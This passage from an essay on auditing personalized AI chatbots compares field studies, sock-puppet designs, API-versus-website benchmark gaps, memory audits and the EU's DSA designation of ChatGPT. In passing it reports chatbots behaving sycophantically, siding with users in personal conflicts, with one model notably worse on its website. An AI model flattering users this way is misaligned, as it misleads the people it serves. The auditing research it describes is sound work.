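| Logged-out crawl | Stateless API calls | How the model answers a stranger | Personalization, and whatever the product adds to the model |
| Sock puppet | A synthetic persona, either described in the prompt or built up through chats on a test account | How answers respond to a history the auditor chose | Whether real histories look like that |
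| Histories from real users | Prompts that users paste into their own accounts, or chats they export | Answers shaped by real memories | People who refuse; what the same person would have got without memory |
| Platform data access | The provider's logs and experiments | Rare problems across millions of chats | Whatever the company does not study or release |

A crawl and an API call match least closely, because a crawler without an account still visits YouTube's own pages, whereas an API call bypasses the chatbot's website. Opening that website in a fresh browser with memory switched off would be closer to a logged-out crawl.

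Unlike a recommender, the model's API lets an auditor ask the same question after the same invented conversation a hundred times and measure how much the answers vary by chance. But the chatbot product might store or use that conversation differently, so the experiment tests how the model responds to a history rather than how the chatbot does.

### Generated answers and private chats

A recommender selects existing items from a catalogue, while a chatbot generates its answers. An auditor of YouTube can count how many of 20 recommendations come from a list of conspiracy channels. A chatbot's answer may be new, so the auditor has no list to check it against and can't use the catalogue's makeup or a chronological feed as a baseline. The auditor must also decide when two differently worded answers count as the same, which raises the same problems as labelling.

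Auditors can avoid this problem by asking for named items they can count, such as five films. But people also ask chatbots for essays and personal advice, and auditors learn little about those responses from testing short lists.

The law has a similar difficulty, because lawmakers wrote the DSA for companies that handle other people's material. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something closer to a publisher of its own content, according to The Next Web.

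Chats are also more private than viewing histories. A donated TikTok file is mostly a list of links, but a chat log can contain someone's own account of an illness or divorce and details about relatives who never agreed to take part. Auditors should therefore expect more people to refuse to share data or to delete some of it than in studies of video platforms, especially for the conversations that matter most.

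### Eight hundred users and thirteen prompts

Users can avoid handing over old chats if they ask new questions on the auditor's behalf. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Participants pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers sent the same prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. Both models are several generations old, so the results demonstrate the method better than they describe today's chatbots.

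Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations. One was "What are some companies I might like? Please list five." Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of the API answers but 35 per cent of the users' answers. For the clothing company Patagonia, the figures were 91 and 37 per cent.

The team measured variety partly with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all the names listed that are name $i$. It calculated this over 100 answers of five names each. If every answer listed the same five companies, $H$ would be $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If no company ever appeared twice, it would be $\ln 500 \approx 6.21$. Users' answers were more varied than API answers on all nine questions, by this measure and two others.

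The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two on medicine and two on ethics. For one of the medical questions, each of the four possible answers was given to at least one user, although only one was right. The team deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this result does not show how often personalization leads to a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested three kinds of sock puppet through the API. The first began with a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and the second began with the WildChat conversation most relevant to the question. The third received a profile, such as a village mayor who cares about public health, followed by five personal details.

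Answers to the profile puppets tended to vary most, sometimes more than answers to real users. This is unsurprising because a profile gives the model half a dozen facts every time, while a real user's stored memories may be few or irrelevant to the question. Greater variation doesn't make profiles the most realistic puppets, since two sets of company lists can be equally varied without sharing a single company. A realistic puppet should also reproduce the proportions in which users get each answer. The team makes a similar point and suggests that other researchers use its field data to calibrate their puppets.

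A further test ran 514 benchmark questions past ten simulated users. For GPT-4o mini, the puppets with random histories gave at least one answer that was absent from ten stateless runs on 23 per cent of the questions. Some of this is probably chance. If a model gives a certain answer 5 per cent of the time, the probability that the answer is missing from one batch of ten and present in the next is

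$$0.95^{10} \times (1 - 0.95^{10}) \approx 0.24,$$

even if nothing has changed between the batches. Comparing two stateless batches would supply the noise baseline, as Chandio and colleagues did with identical puppets on YouTube.

The study lost participants, as data donation studies do. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 800 finished. Some didn't want to create or log in to a chatbot account, and others gave up because the chatbot was slow. The team also asked for links to some of the chats and examined 50 of them. Only 32 were usable, and four of those showed earlier messages in the same chat, although participants had been told to start a new chat for each question.

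### The same prompts through the API and the website

The field study compared logged-in users with the API, so it changed two things at once. If $Y_{\text{off}}$ is the result on the chatbot's website with memory switched off, the gap splits into

$$Y_{\text{user}} - Y_{\text{API}} = (Y_{\text{user}} - Y_{\text{off}}) + (Y_{\text{off}} - Y_{\text{API}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the user's memory and account. The second is the effect of the product around the model, including hidden instructions, tools, filters and the choice of model version. The field study did not measure $Y_{\text{off}}$.

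Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) later measured the second bracket for newer models in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. (Lead author Jennifer Wang is not the Angelina Wang who led the field study.) Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They put identical questions from nine benchmarks to each website and to the closest matching API, within seconds of each other. They turned off memory and chat history, and opened a fresh browser and a new chat for every question.

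Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the websites, with a standard error of 1.1. All seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The websites were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time through the API and 94.8 per cent on the website.

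Some individual differences are much larger than the averages. One benchmark measures sycophancy by describing a personal conflict twice, with the blame reversed, and checking whether the chatbot sides with the writer both times. On it, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than on the website. An auditor who tested only the API would have badly underestimated how often the chatbot was sycophantic on the website.

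The systems' rankings also differed between the API and the website. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 per cent) but lower on the website (90.8 to 93.9). Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and website rankings was only 0.52. It was weakest where scores were close together, as one would expect, because a small change can then reorder the systems.

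Jennifer Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. When they added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions, the API's answers became about as inconsistent as the website's. But the average absolute gap in accuracy barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy either.

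The team could not confirm that each website used the same version of the model as its API, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different models. It also used paid accounts, including ChatGPT Enterprise ones, and results could differ on free accounts. Whatever caused the gap, a score from one did not reliably predict the score from the other, so the API is not a reliable substitute for the website.

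Memory was off throughout, so it cannot explain these differences. Some of the gap in the 2025 field study may therefore have come from the product rather than from personalization, though how much is unknown. The 2.1-point difference in consistency is much smaller than Tesla's fall from 93 to 35 per cent, but a good model has less room to vary on the benchmark, where most questions have right answers, than when it lists companies that someone might like.

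The field study's puppets are the best evidence that personalization still mattered. Profiles made their answers more varied, and the website could not have caused this because the puppets used the same API as the stateless calls. To measure the effect for real users, an auditor could have each participant ask every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Comparing the two memory-off answers would show how much answers vary by chance, and comparing the memory-on answers with the memory-off answers would show what memory adds.

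### Testing what a chatbot remembers

Auditors usually can't study a chatbot's own memory through its API, because the API leaves that feature out. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) instead automated the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, from age and diet to medical history, and gave each chatbot this information over a series of conversations. They ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts in June and July 2026.

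This sock-puppet audit has a built-in check on the training. The team chose unusual values for the attributes, so a chatbot that later produced one had probably remembered it rather than guessed. A language model had written the personas' side of the conversations in advance, so the personas did not react to the chatbots' replies the way the AI agents on X reacted to posts.

In one condition, the personas mentioned personal facts while asking for help with ordinary tasks and never asked the chatbot to remember anything. The team then deleted the chat history but kept the chatbot's stored memories. It looked for the facts on the page where users can see what the chatbot has saved about them, if there was one, and asked the chatbot about each attribute directly. Finally, it deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

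| Chatbot | Attributes on the visible memory page | Attributes revealed by direct questions at least once | Direct answers that revealed the fact, memories kept | Direct answers that revealed the fact, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
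| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |

On average, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page did. ChatGPT's page showed little more than half of what direct questions revealed. Asking a chatbot in general terms what it remembered revealed more than the page did for Gemini, Copilot and Replika, but less for ChatGPT and Claude, and it revealed less than direct questions for all five. Claude revealed 6 per cent of the attributes when asked in general terms and 25.3 per cent when the team asked about them one at a time.

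The middle columns differ for the same reason that reach differs from share in a recommendation audit. One column gives the share of answers in which ChatGPT revealed the fact, 35 per cent, while the other counts an attribute if it was revealed at least once. If each of three independent attempts has a 35 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 73 per cent. Comparing two memory audits therefore requires checking how many attempts were made in each.

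Jarin and colleagues interpret the gap as memory that users can't see. But in their own deletion tests, some facts remained recoverable after everything was deleted, so deleting the chat history may also have been incomplete, and some of the "hidden" memories could have come from old chats. A user would be right to object in either case, but the remedies differ, and an outsider can't tell which one applies.

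The deletion figures are also hard to interpret. In one condition, Copilot revealed facts almost as often after deletion as before. In another, where the personas pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored more facts but revealed only 1.9 per cent after deletion. The study used only two personas, and the product may have changed during the two months, so it is unclear which figure is typical. Giving the personas unusual values also does little to rule out correct guesses about attributes with few possible values, such as gender or whether someone drinks. A control account that had never received the facts would show how often such guesses succeed.

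Bot detection limited which chatbots the team could test, just as it limits which platforms other auditors can test. The team dropped Grok because its defences prevented reliable automation, and had to log in to the other chatbots by hand. The study still establishes that a memory page can omit facts the chatbot will readily produce. Volunteers who donate their data by exporting that page may therefore be handing over an incomplete record of what personalizes their answers.

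### Studies by the companies themselves

Some problems are too rare for any of these designs to detect. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examined whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names, which it may know from an earlier chat. OpenAI calls this first-person fairness because the person affected is the one using the chatbot. The method resembles the old résumé experiments in that it compares responses to the same request under different names.

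OpenAI analysed millions of real requests. To protect users' privacy, it used a language model to process the chats and report only overall trends to the researchers. OpenAI found that users' names made no difference to the general quality of the answers. The language model classified differences as reflecting a harmful stereotype in about 0.1 per cent of cases, and in up to about 1 per cent in some domains with older chatbot models. Requests to write a story produced these differences most often.

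Outsiders would struggle to measure a rate that low. At 0.1 per cent, the 10,400 answers from the 800 people in the field study would include about ten such cases. Those would be hard to recognize, because an auditor can detect a stereotype of this kind only by comparing answers to the same request under different names.

The result depends heavily on the model that read the chats. On public chats, its ratings for gender stereotypes matched those of human raters more than 90 per cent of the time, but its ratings for race and ethnicity matched less often. It also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, which could be a real difference or could mean the model is worse at detecting racial stereotypes. OpenAI published the instructions it used so that outsiders could run similar experiments, but outsiders can't apply them to the private chats behind the headline figure.

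Companies can also study what personalization does to people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, randomly assigned 992 participants to one of three chatbots. One had summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, another had the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, and the third had no information about the participant. Participants talked to their chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

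How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalized. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Without the third group, researchers could easily have mistaken the effects of familiarity for effects of memory.

This experiment did not need a company's logs. The team recruited participants through a commercial survey site and added the personal information to the model's instructions. An academic group with enough money could do the same through an API, so outsiders can randomize personalization more easily in a chatbot than in a social media feed. But they would be testing their own version of the product, as Liu and colleagues did with their imitation YouTube.

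### ChatGPT under the DSA

Outsiders may soon have a legal way to get data from the real product. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. It was the first generative AI service subject to the Act's strictest rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

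The label "search engine" leaves it unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. The European Commission's press release calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can answer prompts with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties will apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They are less sure about ordinary chat, but they think there is a case that it is one of the "related systems" whose risks the DSA also requires companies to assess. The Commission says it will be able to investigate any related system where applicable, but it has not said that chat is one.

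If only search counts, auditors of personalization could study how ChatGPT selects and cites news sites, but perhaps not how it uses private details it remembers from a teenager's chats. The argument for including chat is fairly strong, because the risks OpenAI must assess include effects on minors and on mental well-being, which seem at least as likely to arise in a long conversation as in a web search.

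Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) lists the resulting duties in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. They include yearly paid audits and access for vetted researchers under Article 40(4), both already required of other very large services. OpenAI must also offer at least one recommendation system that does not use profiling, and publish a repository of the advertisements it runs.

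The option without profiling could be especially useful. If it covered ChatGPT's answers, auditors could compare the usual product with an official unpersonalized version, much as they use the Following feed on X. That version would supply the missing $Y_{\text{off}}$ without the changes that come with switching to an API. But the designation leaves open whether an answer written by a model counts as a recommendation.

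Researchers will also gain access to publicly accessible data under Article 40(12), but this is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network such as Reddit, because almost everything in ChatGPT is private. To study memory, researchers will therefore depend on Article 40(4), under which they could ask for OpenAI's own experiments with memory switched on and off, if it has run any, or for dated records of product changes.

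That route is still largely untested. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September that the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. Twelve days later, Weller said regulators had not approved any requests, so AlgorithmWatch may have applied without yet receiving data. The designation covers only one of the five chatbots in the memory audit, ChatGPT. Researchers who want to repeat that audit on Claude or Replika will need test accounts and automated browsers, which the companies' terms of service may forbid.
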